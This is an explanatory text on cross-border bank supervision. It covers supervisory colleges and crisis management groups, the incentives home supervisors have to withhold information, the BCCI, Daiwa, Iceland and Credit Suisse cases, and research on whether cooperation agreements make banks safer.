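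The PRA can only be an observer, because the UK is no longer in the EU. The Swedish supervisor must invite it if the London branch is important to the group and UK secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. It may, but need not, invite supervisors of less important offices outside the EU. If Tarn held a third of all deposits in a non-EU country, but its office there accounted for only 0.8% of the group's assets, that country's supervisor could therefore have no right to an invitation. Members who object to an optional observer, or to the assessment of its secrecy rules, must give full reasons in writing by a deadline, and those who stay silent count as having agreed.

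Observers also see less. The home supervisor may limit them to the agenda items that bear on their own work, and it gives them information on the same basis. Members have stronger rights. If the Swedish supervisor thinks a report from Hungary is irrelevant to Poland, it must consult the Polish supervisor and give it the key points before deciding not to share the report, so that the Polish supervisor can judge for itself. This helps because people can't easily ask for a document they don't know exists.

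The college mainly produces joint decisions on how much capital and liquidity the bank needs. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose before its creditors do. International rules require capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Supervisors add to this requirement for risks that the minimum doesn't cover well, such as poor management or heavy dependence on a few borrowers. In a sample of banks reviewed in the EBA's *Supervisory Convergence 2025* (2026), the average addition was 2.1%.

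Suppose the Polish subsidiary has risk-weighted assets of 30 billion. The Polish supervisor doubts the quality of its loans and wants it to hold an extra 3% in capital, or 900 million. The Swedish supervisor thinks 2%, or 600 million, is enough. Under the higher requirement, Tarn would have to keep another 300 million in Poland, where it would protect Polish depositors but could not easily help the group if losses arose elsewhere. The supervisors could therefore disagree about where the capital should be even if they agreed about the loans.

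They have four months to reach a joint decision, starting when the Swedish supervisor submits its report on the group's risks. If they can't agree, the Swedish supervisor sets the requirement for the group and the Polish supervisor sets the one for the Polish subsidiary, after each has considered the other's views. Either can refer the dispute to the EBA before the deadline, and the EBA can impose a settlement. Unless the EBA does so, the Polish supervisor makes the final decision on the subsidiary, so the Swedish supervisor has to persuade it with evidence.

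Supervisors can't negotiate about capital without knowing the basis for each other's figures. The European Commission therefore requires supervisors in a college to exchange the results of their reviews, including inspection findings, stress tests, opinions of the bank's governance and any measures they plan to take. At least once a year, they must also exchange agreed indicators of capital, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profitability and concentration of risk. The PRA can contribute to the shared risk assessment, but the resulting decision doesn't bind it or cover the London branch.

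The rules for meetings are also stricter than under the Basel principles. The college must meet at least once a year unless every member agrees to a different frequency. The home supervisor chooses whether to meet in person or online. If it rejects an agenda item that a member proposed, it must explain why when asked. Participants must exchange papers "well in advance". Each authority should send people who can, as far as possible, commit it to the decisions planned for the meeting.

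### When a crisis management group takes over

A college supervises a bank while it is in business. For the most important banks, a separate crisis management group plans for the bank's possible failure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, called for these groups in 2011, after the financial crisis showed how badly prepared governments were.

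The crisis management group makes different decisions from the college, so its membership is different. Besides supervisors, it includes finance ministries, the authorities responsible for deposit insurance, and central banks, which can lend to a bank that is short of cash. It also includes resolution authorities, which take control of a failing bank and can sell it, split it up or impose its losses on investors. A country normally belongs only if its part of the bank matters to the bank's resolution, so a host country can belong to the college but not to the crisis management group.

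The crisis management group works mainly on two documents. The bank writes a recovery plan, which sets out how it would restore its finances after heavy losses, for instance by selling a subsidiary. The authorities write a resolution plan, which sets out what they would do if the recovery plan failed. In some countries the supervisory college remains responsible for reviewing the recovery plan. Banks without a crisis management group rely on the supervisory college for crisis planning, or on a resolution college, which serves much the same purpose as the group.

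Under the Basel Committee's principles, the crisis group takes over the lead from the college once a bank has deteriorated so far that it may no longer be viable. The home supervisor judges when that is, as there is no fixed point. It should also keep significantly affected hosts outside the crisis group informed, with at least an overview of the main parts of the plans, but the law may limit how much it can tell them during an actual crisis.

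In 2017 most home supervisors that ran both kinds of group told the Committee that they had no formal procedure for passing information between them. This is worrying because people would have to work out who may be told what in a crisis, when they have least time. Hosts were even less satisfied with home supervisors that ran only a college. Most hosts described their contribution to crisis discussions in colleges as limited or non-existent.

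EU colleges must agree an emergency procedure in advance and review it every year. If the Polish supervisor discovers that Tarn's subsidiary is in serious trouble, it must alert the Swedish supervisor without undue delay. The Swedish supervisor must then tell the affected members and the EBA at least what happened and why, the expected effects, what the authorities and the bank are doing about it, and the latest capital and liquidity figures. Supervisors can share this information by telephone but must confirm it in writing. They must also coordinate their public statements as far as possible, because a reassuring statement from the Swedish supervisor would do little good if the Polish supervisor then announced an emergency.

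### How well colleges perform

Most of the evidence on colleges comes from supervisors describing their own work, or from the EBA, which is itself a member of the colleges it monitors. The EBA followed six banking colleges closely in 2025 and attended nine of their meetings. It chose a varied group, partly by looking for colleges with room to improve. Its findings can therefore show how colleges go wrong, but not how often they do.

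The EBA rated cooperation in the six colleges as good overall. Members generally exchanged information and noticed early signs of trouble, such as worsening loans or falling capital ratios. Most of the colleges invited the bank's managers and let members question them. But the home supervisor sometimes led most of the exchange, and in some cases also did most of the critical questioning. The EBA considers it natural for the home supervisor to lead, but wants host supervisors to be more active.

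Some papers arrived only shortly before the meeting. A host that receives a long risk assessment the evening before can do little except listen, so lateness could be one reason hosts are passive, though the EBA doesn't draw that connection. Discussions also tended to go through the bank one office at a time, which left less room for risks that run across the group. Some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing, and said little about the proposed capital and liquidity figures when they met to assess the group's risks.

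The Basel Committee's 2017 survey covered more countries and found a similar imbalance. Home and host supervisors both thought sharing had improved since 2015 and that they received about the right amount of information. But home supervisors more often agreed "strongly", and hosts wanted more detail about the group as a whole. Hosts were also unsure how much their contributions influenced the final assessment, and some didn't understand the conditions for joining a college. The hosts' lower ratings are probably the better guide to how well sharing works, because hosts can only guess what home supervisors have held back and why.

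The survey also found ordinary causes of delay. Supervisors hesitated when a request came without a clear reason, or when they weren't sure what their agreement allowed them to send. Surprisingly, having a special team for such requests, rather than leaving them to the examiners in charge of the bank, made no apparent difference. Hosts that attended every two years or less often were less satisfied than those that attended annually.

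A much larger group of colleges deals with money laundering. EU authorities must set one up for any financial firm that operates in at least three member states, so they can compare how well its offices detect criminal money. The EBA's *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25* (2025) counted 258 such colleges in May 2025. More than half had three to five members, and the largest had 32.

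These colleges have become fairly good at exchanging information but are much less good at acting on it together. Only 19% reported ever agreeing on a common approach or joint action, such as inspecting a firm together. Some firms may have no problem that needs a joint response, so a low figure isn't a failure in itself. But EBA staff who attended meetings found that most of the colleges they followed made no serious attempt to find out whether a joint response was needed. In one college, several supervisors had identified similar faults at the same firm, and nobody suggested aligning the remedies. Another had agreed a joint response that proved insufficient, but didn't consider a tougher one.

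The EBA attributes part of the trouble to too many meetings about low-risk firms. About 45% of the colleges had agreed to meet once a year, and many lead supervisors chose that frequency regardless of the firm's risk. Staff therefore had less time for high-risk firms, and some members stopped attending. Others sent people who knew too little about their own authority's recent inspections to contribute much. Meetings went better when the lead supervisor collected information beforehand on a standard spreadsheet and asked the firm to speak about one specific topic. A new EU agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, took over the monitoring in January 2026.

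Banking colleges have found equally simple improvements. The EBA praised supervisors who told the college about their inspections as they happened, and those who invited host supervisors to meetings with the bank throughout the year. These practices need no new legal powers, and they let hosts ask questions before the home supervisor has reached its conclusions.

### One firm that is not a bank

Central banks have adapted the same idea to SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. When a bank in Brazil pays one in Japan, the instruction usually travels over SWIFT's network. SWIFT isn't a bank, because it takes no deposits and doesn't move the money, so it has no capital ratio for supervisors to review. But a long outage, or a flaw that let thieves forge messages, could disrupt payments in almost every country.

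The central banks of the Group of Ten oversee SWIFT together. The National Bank of Belgium leads because SWIFT is based there, and the bank's staff handle most of the daily contact with the company. The bank has signed bilateral MoUs with the other central banks and has a separate arrangement with SWIFT. The overseers concentrate on how the company manages risk, protects information, keeps its service running, plans new technology and communicates with its users. They have long relied mainly on persuasion, which has some effect because the banks that own SWIFT answer to many of the same authorities.

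This arrangement also has tiers. Senior officials from the Group of Ten central banks set the policy, and a technical group does the detailed work. Since 2012, central banks from other large economies, including China and India, have been able to discuss the conclusions and priorities in a wider forum.

SWIFT's college differs most from Tarn's in what the other members contribute. The PRA gives Tarn's home supervisor information from its own inspections of Tarn's London branch. The Bank of Japan has no comparable part of SWIFT to supervise, so it relies largely on what the Belgians and SWIFT show it about the company's inner workings. It has a seat because Japan's financial system depends on the network, and it can offer technical expertise and knowledge of how Japanese banks use the service.

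## Why supervisors hold back when a bank is in trouble

Supervisors find it easy to be frank about a healthy bank, but once the bank weakens, each has to think about depositors and taxpayers at home, who can lose money if their supervisor is candid with counterparts abroad. D'Hulster (2011) argued in *Cross border banking supervision*, a World Bank working paper, that cooperation then breaks down unless governments have agreed beforehand how to deal with a failing bank and share the losses. International bodies were promoting supervisory colleges as a remedy for the failures of 2008, but she thought better practice in colleges would not be enough because the supervisors' interests would still conflict.

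The conflict comes from how the Concordat divides the work. Suppose Tarn's shipping loans have gone bad and most of the losses are at head office. The OCC oversees the whole group and will probably know first, but the Irish supervisor controls what the subsidiary may send to its parent. If the Irish supervisor hears that Tarn is in danger, it can forbid the subsidiary to lend to head office or pay it a dividend. This is ring-fencing, a host supervisor's order that keeps a bank's local assets in the host country. It protects Irish depositors but deprives Tarn of money that might have saved it. The OCC therefore has a reason to delay telling the Irish supervisor.

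Supervisors' incentives to share information depend on whether the parent bank or a subsidiary is in trouble, as Ahmad Fontán, Beck and colleagues (2019) explain in *Banking Supervision and Resolution in the EU*. When the parent is in trouble, the home supervisor wants to delay and say little, especially if the subsidiary matters to the group. When an important subsidiary is in trouble, the home supervisor wants to share information, but the host supervisor is tempted to exaggerate because an alarming report may persuade the parent to send capital. A home supervisor that knows this will probably discount the host's warnings, even accurate ones. In either case, the host may also ring-fence the subsidiary.

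### An invented example

The following figures are invented. If the OCC stays silent, Tarn has a 30% chance of failing, and a failure costs the United States $10 billion and Ireland $6 billion. If the OCC warns the Irish supervisor, the supervisor ring-fences the subsidiary. Tarn can no longer draw on it, so its chance of failing rises to 35%. A failure still costs the United States $10 billion, but it costs Ireland only $1 billion, because the subsidiary's assets remain available to repay its depositors.

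| | Probability of failure | Expected cost to home | Expected cost to host | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The OCC stays silent | 30% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| The OCC warns Ireland | 35% | 3.5 | 0.35 | 3.85 |

If the OCC gives the warning, the two countries together are better off by 0.95, but the United States alone is worse off by 0.5. An OCC that counts only American losses therefore stays silent.

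The Irish supervisor could promise not to ring-fence, but the OCC would have little reason to believe it. After hearing the warning, Ireland can expect to lose 1.8 if it keeps the promise and 0.35 if it breaks it. An MoU wouldn't help much, since no court enforces it.

A payment from Ireland to the United States would solve the problem. The OCC needs at least 0.5 to make up for the greater risk of failure, and Ireland gains 1.45 from the warning, so any payment between those two amounts leaves both countries better off. Ireland could instead agree to contribute to American losses only if Tarn failed after a warning. Since that happens 35% of the time, the contribution would have to be between about 1.43 and 4.14. This would be a simple version of the loss-sharing agreement that D'Hulster had in mind.

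The two countries have to make the agreement before Tarn is in trouble. If the OCC asks the Irish supervisor what Ireland would pay for some news about Tarn, the supervisor can infer most of the news from the question and ring-fence the subsidiary without paying anything. But while Tarn is healthy, neither government feels much urgency about dividing losses that may never occur.

The conflict gets worse as the bank weakens. Suppose that when Tarn is healthy, sharing a concern raises the probability of failure only from 1% to 1.1%. The expected cost to the United States is then 10 million dollars, compared with 500 million in the earlier example. If Irish help with other banks is worth 100 million to the OCC, it will share this concern but hide the one in the earlier example. Years of good cooperation on a healthy bank are therefore weak evidence about what will happen in a crisis.

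The numerical example leaves out some reasons for the OCC to be frank. A host that hears early might help, for instance by having its central bank lend to the local business. If that made failure less likely, the OCC would want to give the warning. The example also assumes that the OCC's silence stays secret and does it no harm later. Supervisors have options between a full warning and silence, such as answering only the exact question or sending figures that are six months old.

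### Small hosts

Some host countries depend on a foreign bank that does little of its business there. According to Beck (2025), the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2017, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. Beck writes that cooperating with such a small host is an afterthought for the home supervisor. Many smaller countries in central and south-eastern Europe are in a similar position with banks from western Europe.

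In the invented example, the home supervisor has little to fear from warning a small host, because ring-fencing 0.4% of the bank's assets would barely change its chance of survival. But the home supervisor also has little to gain, and each additional authority that knows about a problem adds some risk of a leak. So home supervisors probably neglect small hosts more often than they deceive them. Small hosts also have little to retaliate with, since a home supervisor in Rome or Vienna needs much less from Sarajevo than the OCC needs from the PRA.

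Politics can make it harder for a small host country to press its demands. Ahmad Fontán and colleagues point out that a country hoping to join the EU may hesitate to challenge EU supervisors while it relies on EU money for technical assistance. *Host's Dilemma in International Political Economy* (Iaydjiev, 2016) says that host regulators in countries dominated by foreign banks lack control in practice.

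A host supervisor that doesn't expect a warning may ring-fence a foreign bank's local subsidiary on its own suspicions. When investors began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, many supervisors in neighbouring countries raised capital requirements for the local subsidiaries of Greek banks, made them retain profits and limited their lending to their parents. Ahmad Fontán and colleagues judge that these measures kept the subsidiaries relatively isolated from their parents' crisis. The hosts could see the danger without a confidential report because the price of Greek government bonds was public.

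Supervisors can also ring-fence a bank by restricting its movement of cash or ordering it to turn a branch into a subsidiary. *Ring-fencing cross-border banks* (D'Hulster and Ötker-Robe, 2015) found that such measures were becoming more popular with both home and host supervisors, despite progress on international plans for failing banks. Ring-fencing is less effective when a subsidiary relies on its parent's computers and back office, because the subsidiary may be unable to operate alone however much cash it has.

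Ring-fencing can also hurt the host countries. A multinational bank can move money from a strong subsidiary to a weak one, and during the financial crisis parents supported subsidiaries in the Baltic countries and Portugal (Lóránth, Segura and Zeng, 2023). A country that traps money may later need another country to release it. If one small host ring-fences, it hardly affects the group, but if fifteen do so in the same month, they could bring down a parent that would otherwise have survived.

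Governments faced this danger in the autumn of 2008, when they feared that western banks would all try to leave eastern Europe at once. The International Monetary Fund, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and others brought the banks together with their home and host supervisors at meetings in Vienna. Many of the banks promised to recapitalise their subsidiaries in the region and renew their loans to them. The promises did not settle how governments would divide the losses if a bank failed, but they gave each host some reason to believe that others would not rush to withdraw. The Vienna Initiative, as the meetings became known, has since warned that a college looks at one bank at a time, although its actions can affect countries with no seat in it.

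Statistical studies also link foreign deposits to later intervention by home supervisors, but these studies report averages, so finding out whether an official kept a particular secret, or why, requires looking at individual banks.

### BCCI, closed in 1991

BCCI had offices in more than 60 countries, and no supervisor took responsibility for the whole of it. Its two main banks were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally in charge of the group, which did 98% of its business elsewhere. In 1985 that supervisor suggested that the Bank of England become BCCI's lead supervisor and make it incorporate its British business separately. The Bank discouraged the idea, and Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told Parliament, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

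Luxembourg then pressed for a college of supervisors, and in 1988 those of Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, Spain and Switzerland began to meet. *The BCCI Affair* (1992), a report by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, describes the meetings in its chapter *The Regulators*. At the first meeting, the supervisors talked with BCCI's managers and auditors about the bank's enormous loans to a few customers, but set no timetable for reducing them. When the supervisors considered inviting other countries, perhaps including the United States, Swaleh Naqvi, a senior BCCI manager, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable. In the spring of 1989 the auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any particular action.

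Naqvi had a good reason to keep the Americans out. BCCI secretly controlled First American, a bank in Washington, through shareholders who had borrowed from BCCI to buy their shares. The Federal Reserve had approved the purchase in 1981 after lawyers and shareholders assured it that BCCI was not providing the money. Proof of the loans would have shown the Federal Reserve that it had been lied to.

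What the Bank of England told the Federal Reserve changed within a few months. According to *The Regulators*, it happened as follows:

- In late 1989 a Bank of England official told the Federal Reserve informally that some of First American's shareholders had loans from BCCI, possibly secured by their shares.
- In early 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI's managers had lied to it and that there was fraud. In April the Bank accepted a rescue in which the government of Abu Dhabi would cover BCCI's losses and Price Waterhouse would sign the accounts.
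- That spring the Federal Reserve asked for more about the loans. The Bank of England replied that it had had difficulty obtaining the information and would continue to investigate. The loans secured on the shares came to 850 million dollars.
- In November 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve about an auditors' report that described the loans. A Federal Reserve examiner read it in London on 10 December, and a formal investigation began on 3 January 1991.

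Kerry and Brown conclude that the Bank of England withheld the information to protect the rescue and avoid a run, and that this delayed the American investigation by about eight months. If they are right, the case is close to a natural experiment on D'Hulster's argument, because the Bank volunteered a tip about BCCI when doing so endangered nothing in London, but became evasive towards the same agency once sharing information could endanger the rescue.

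An English judge, Lord Justice Bingham, reached a milder conclusion after an inquiry with access to the Bank's papers and more than 200 witnesses. According to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's summary in Hansard (1992), the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long and missed the significance of what it heard, but had not acted in bad faith or taken part in a cover-up. On this account, the Bank grasped the scale of the fraud only in June 1991. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Bank could have held back what it knew about the American loans without understanding how far the fraud went. Bingham's task was to judge British supervision, and the Chancellor's statement did not answer the senators' specific charge, which an opposition peer, Lord Peston, complained about the same day. The senators inferred the Bank's motive largely from the timing.

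Secrecy law was an obstacle too. The British government accepted that confidentiality rules made it hard to share information with countries outside the European Community. In a Commons debate two weeks later, also recorded in Hansard (1992), it promised to raise the matter with its partners. But the law can't fully explain the silence of 1990, because it had not prevented the tip a few months earlier.

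Incompetence also did a lot of damage. Even within the United States, agencies failed to tell each other about BCCI, and a loss-sharing agreement between London and Washington would not have changed that. The Treasury learned from the Central Intelligence Agency in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but didn't tell the Federal Reserve. Tax investigators told the Federal Reserve in early 1989, but it didn't follow up properly. In 1990 a federal prosecutor in Florida refused to give the Federal Reserve a report it had asked for.

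The Federal Reserve had its own conflict of interest in 1991. First American was weak, and the Federal Reserve needed about $190 million from Abu Dhabi to support it. Kerry and Brown found that the Federal Reserve therefore pressed Abu Dhabi less hard for a full account than it pressed other shareholders, and did not seek to have BCCI closed worldwide.

Hong Kong, which joined the college in 1989, had already started to protect itself. Its banking commissioner, David Carse, worried that the group's 1990 accounts were late and pressed BCCI's Hong Kong subsidiary to reduce its lending to the rest of the group. That lending fell by about 98% in the first half of 1991. Carse (1991) reported to the governor that the college then summoned his representative to London at short notice without saying why. On 2 July, three days before the other supervisors closed the group, the representative learned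 that they were about to act. The reduced lending had protected the subsidiary's assets from the fraud elsewhere in the group, and Carse, who thought the subsidiary was sound, kept it open on 6 July. But it still shared BCCI's name, and by 17 July it was under the control of a provisional liquidator.

### Daiwa, 1995

In July 1995 Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, wrote to its president and confessed to about 1.1 billion dollars in losses. He had hidden them for more than a decade by selling securities that belonged to the bank and its customers and forging the records. Daiwa's managers told Japan's finance ministry, then its home supervisor, on 8 August and the Federal Reserve on 18 September. In the almost six weeks between, the ministry did not tell American supervisors about the crime, and Daiwa continued to hide the loss from them.

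The ministry had a reason to hold back. Japanese banks were in serious difficulty, and on 30 August it announced the failure of Hyogo Bank, a regional lender. It was reasonable to fear how markets would react to news of a billion-dollar fraud at one of the country's larger banks. When Daiwa did disclose the loss, Japanese banks had to pay more to borrow dollars abroad.

The delay in the Daiwa case fits the claim that a home supervisor is tempted to protect its own financial system, but it fits the argument about loss-sharing less well. Daiwa could absorb the loss, and the American authorities didn't face a large bill if they weren't told. A payment agreed in advance would have made little difference to officials whose main worry was confidence in Japan. The finance ministry was also used to settling banks' problems quietly, and may have treated the New York loss the same way. Politics and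 habit probably explain the delay better than any calculation about who would pay.

The case also shows what can happen when a supervisor is found to have kept quiet. In November American supervisors ordered Daiwa to close its business in the United States, and the bank later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid a fine of 340 million dollars. Japan's finance minister acknowledged that his ministry should have told the Americans sooner. However, the punishment fell mainly on the bank rather than on the officials who had kept quiet. American examiners had also missed the fraud, although they inspected the branch several times while it was going on.

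### The Icelandic banks, 2008

Iceland's three largest banks, Landsbanki, Kaupthing and Glitnir, grew until their assets were around nine times the size of the country's economy. Landsbanki collected much of its money abroad through an internet savings account called Icesave, which it offered in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. Because it ran Icesave through branches, the Icelandic supervisor was mainly responsible for overseeing its solvency, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund was supposed to compensate savers up to a limit. All three banks collapsed within a few days in October 2008.

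In February 2008, the governors of Iceland's central bank warned ministers that the country's banks were in grave danger, according to the April 2010 report of the Special Investigation Commission set up by Iceland's parliament. Over the following months, ministers kept reassuring foreign audiences. Nout Wellink, president of the Dutch central bank, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the Icelandic supervisor had lied to his staff about Landsbanki's condition. The supervisor rejected the accusation.

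Iceland's incentives were much as D'Hulster describes. It could not afford to rescue its banks, and a frank warning to London or The Hague could have started a run. There was no agreement on who would bear the losses. But secrecy can't have been the whole problem, because the British authorities already had serious doubts. In April 2008 the Bank of England refused to lend Iceland's central bank foreign currency and offered instead to help it find ways to shrink the banks. The British supervisor spent months that year pressing Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, which would have given the supervisor more control over the assets behind the deposits. Landsbanki resisted, and European rules on branches gave Britain, as the host country, little power to insist.

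The Commission also found a great deal of incompetence. The Icelandic supervisor was too small to oversee banks of that size and did not use the powers it had. The Commission judged that the supervisor's director, three central bank governors and three former ministers had been negligent. Even an honest supervisor with strong reasons to share has little to tell its partners if it does not understand its banks.

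When the banks failed, Iceland and Britain both ring-fenced. Iceland moved domestic deposits into new banks and left the Icesave deposits in the old Landsbanki. On 8 October Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under a law passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks to deal with terrorism and other threats. The same day, the British authorities took control of Kaupthing's London subsidiary, and Kaupthing itself collapsed the next day. The parent probably could not have lasted much longer, but home supervisors fear this kind of action, in which a host protects local depositors and hastens the parent's failure. Ahmad Fontán and colleagues count the Icelandic banks among the cross-border failures that governments handled nationally, and rather chaotically, because they had no tools for handling them jointly.

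### Credit Suisse, 2023

After 2008, governments tried to provide those tools. Beck notes in *Cross-border bank regulation after the crisis* that earlier cooperation had concentrated on day-to-day supervision. The largest banks now had crisis management groups and resolution plans. They also had to issue bonds that the authorities could write off or convert into shares if the bank failed, and to place some of this protection in their foreign subsidiaries. Investors would take losses that governments had previously argued about, and host countries could draw on the protection without seizing assets. In the invented example, this would reduce Ireland's loss of 6 before anyone gave a warning, so Ireland would have less reason to ring-fence.

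Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the first big test. Customers withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022, after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, worked through the options with the main American and British authorities over the winter. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with support from the state and the Swiss National Bank. The Financial Stability Board's review that October found that the crisis management group had helped the main authorities work together, but that communication with host authorities outside the core of the group needed to improve.

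This was a clear improvement on 1990 and 2008. The most important hosts knew about the trouble months before the end, and they did not respond by splitting up the bank. That is some evidence for D'Hulster's argument that arranging for losses in advance makes frankness safer. But Credit Suisse was important to New York and London, whose authorities could do Switzerland a lot of harm if it misled them, so the case is weak evidence about small hosts. The bank's published results also showed the withdrawals, so Switzerland had less to hide.

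The Swiss authorities also did not use the resolution plan they had prepared with their foreign partners. They chose a sale to another Swiss bank under emergency legislation, partly because they feared that resolution would set off a wider crisis. The plan may well have helped in the negotiations, but governments still don't know whether the foreign partners would have kept cooperating if the Swiss authorities had used it to impose losses in several countries. In a 2019 speech published by ECB Banking Supervision, the speaker described a lingering fear that failing banks would still be handled country by country, despite the new tools, and said this fear was leading countries to put up barriers that went beyond the agreed international standards.

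Some of the worst holding back took place inside the Swiss government. In December 2024, a parliamentary commission of inquiry criticised Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, for telling his cabinet colleagues too little about the bank. Officials had discussed it at unrecorded encounters that they called "non-meetings". Maurer was afraid of leaks and didn't trust his colleagues to keep the secret. The incentive argument can't explain why he held back, because they would have shared any Swiss losses equally with him.

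## Whether cooperation agreements make banks safer

BCCI, Daiwa and the Icelandic banks are well known because they went wrong. When an MoU helps two supervisors deal with bad loans in time, few outsiders hear about it. To find out whether agreements make banks safer on average, researchers have to compare many banks, including those where nothing dramatic happened.

The main attempt to find out whether cooperation agreements make banks safer is *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner. The three economists searched supervisors' websites and official documents for agreements between 1995 and 2013 among the 93 countries mentioned earlier. By 2013, 522 of the 4,278 possible pairs of countries (about 12%) had an agreement of some kind. The search left out nearly all of Asia, including Japan and China. The economists found no information about 880 pairs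 and assumed that these had no agreement, though they also ran a check without them.

### Measuring coverage and safety

Supervisors sign agreements for whole countries, but the economists wanted to explain the safety of individual banks. So for each bank and year, they calculated the bank's coverage, which is the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets in countries that had an agreement with its home supervisor. Suppose a bank has 50% of these assets in Ireland, 30% in Poland and 20% in Brazil. If its home supervisor has agreements with Ireland and Poland but not Brazil, the bank's coverage is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

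The average coverage of the 197 banks in the study was 0.6, far above 12%, because supervisors mostly sign agreements with countries where their banks do business. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average, was 0.445. That is close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so most banks must have had coverage near 0 or 1.

Large banks rarely fail, so Beck and colleagues measured safety with the Z-score, an estimate of how far a bank is from insolvency:

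*Z* = (*ROA* + *E/A*) / *σ*(*ROA*)

*ROA* is the bank's profit as a share of its assets, *E/A* is its capital as a share of its assets, and *σ*(*ROA*) is the standard deviation of *ROA* over three years. A bank with profits of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of 20. Its profits would have to fall by 20 standard deviations to use up its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

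Three annual figures give only a rough estimate of how much a bank's profits vary. A bank with nearly identical profits in all three years gets an enormous score, and the highest in the sample was above 200,000. The economists used the logarithm of the score, which reduces the influence of such values. A more serious problem is that the Z-score relies on the bank's own accounts. If someone hides losses, as happened at BCCI and Daiwa, the bank can look very safe on this measure.

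As a check, Beck and colleagues looked at how far banks' shares fell on the worst 5% of days for their country's banking sector. Shares in banks with more coverage fell less. This measure doesn't depend on banks' accounts, but it is available only for banks with listed shares, about a third of the sample.

### What they found

The economists compared each bank with itself over time, adjusting for worldwide trends and for characteristics such as the bank's size. In the draft of their study, a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with a Z-score about 24% higher, for example about 25 instead of 20. That increase in coverage is large, roughly what the bank in the example would gain from a new agreement with Ireland.

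Nearly all of the improvement came from steadier profits. Banks with more coverage did not hold noticeably more capital or earn more. One would expect this if supervisors were learning from each other, because a home supervisor can read a subsidiary's capital ratio in its accounts but needs the host's examiners to tell it how risky the loans are.

The effect appeared only in the smaller half of the banks, where the same increase in coverage was associated with a 53% higher Z-score. These banks are small only by the standards of multinational banks. When the economists divided the banks by number of subsidiaries instead, they found an effect only for those with few. They concluded that complexity probably matters more than size.

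These percentages come from the draft. The journal version, *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2022), also reports a larger effect for smaller global banks, but some of its estimates are lower than the draft's. The draft's 53% is based on a coefficient of 1.19. In the journal version's *Online Appendix*, several variants of the test on the smaller banks give coefficients between 0.68 and 0.89, which would mean an improvement of roughly 30% to 40%. These variants use about 400 observations, each covering one bank in one year.

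Agreements also seemed to help more when the home and host supervisors were strict, and when the law required outside auditors to check banks' accounts. In the draft, the effect was more than twice as large where these audits were required. Supervisors can only share what they know, and the Icelandic case suggests they may not know much.

### Did the agreements cause it?

Supervisors might sign an agreement because they are worried about a bank. Banks covered by agreements would then tend to be weaker to begin with, and the comparison would understate the agreements' benefits. Two countries might also sign because their economies are growing closer, and the closer ties might themselves change how risky their banks are.

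To get around this, Beck and colleagues looked for something that makes two countries more likely to sign but has no other effect on their banks. They chose the similarity of the countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They counted a yes as 1, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1, added up the differences between the two countries' votes, divided by the number of resolutions and subtracted the result from 1. If two countries voted the same way on eight resolutions, split yes and no on a ninth, and split yes and abstain on a tenth, the differences would add up to 3 and the similarity would be 0.7.

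Countries that voted alike at the UN were more likely to sign agreements. The economists then estimated the effect on the Z-score using only the part of coverage that UN votes could predict. The estimated effect was still positive, with a p-value of 5.2%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The votes predicted banks' actual coverage poorly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 4.3, and researchers generally want at least 10. A test designed for weak instruments did give a p-value of 2%, but the estimated effect is too large to believe, since one standard deviation more coverage would multiply a bank's Z-score by more than five. Beck and colleagues suggest that the simpler comparison understated the effect because fragile banks attract agreements. But a weak instrument can also produce extreme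 estimates, and this estimate used only 193 observations.

The economists also had to assume that UN votes affect banks only through supervisory agreements. They argue that votes on war and human rights have little to do with banking, but acknowledge that countries that vote alike may have other ties that matter. Their statistical check of the assumption gave a p-value of 1.00, the only possible result, because with a single instrument the method forces the quantities in the check to be uncorrelated.

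The timing of the improvement is better evidence. Banks whose coverage rose sharply had been riskier than banks with no coverage, but the gap was not shrinking before the agreements. Their Z-scores rose soon afterward. The speed of the rise is slightly puzzling, because each score uses three years of profits, so the first scores after an agreement partly reflect the years before it.

Another test in the appendix found no sign that agreements worked less well from 2008 onwards. This is compatible with the argument that supervisors become less frank when a bank is in trouble, because the test treats every year from 2008 to 2013 as a crisis for every bank, while the argument is about the few banks close to failure at the time.

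### Moving the risk elsewhere

If one country scrutinizes a bank's risky loans more closely, the bank may be able to make them from another country. In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) tested this using 268 cooperation agreements. They found that banking groups moved lending and risk into subsidiaries in countries outside the agreements, distorting a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. The effect was stronger where supervision was weak.

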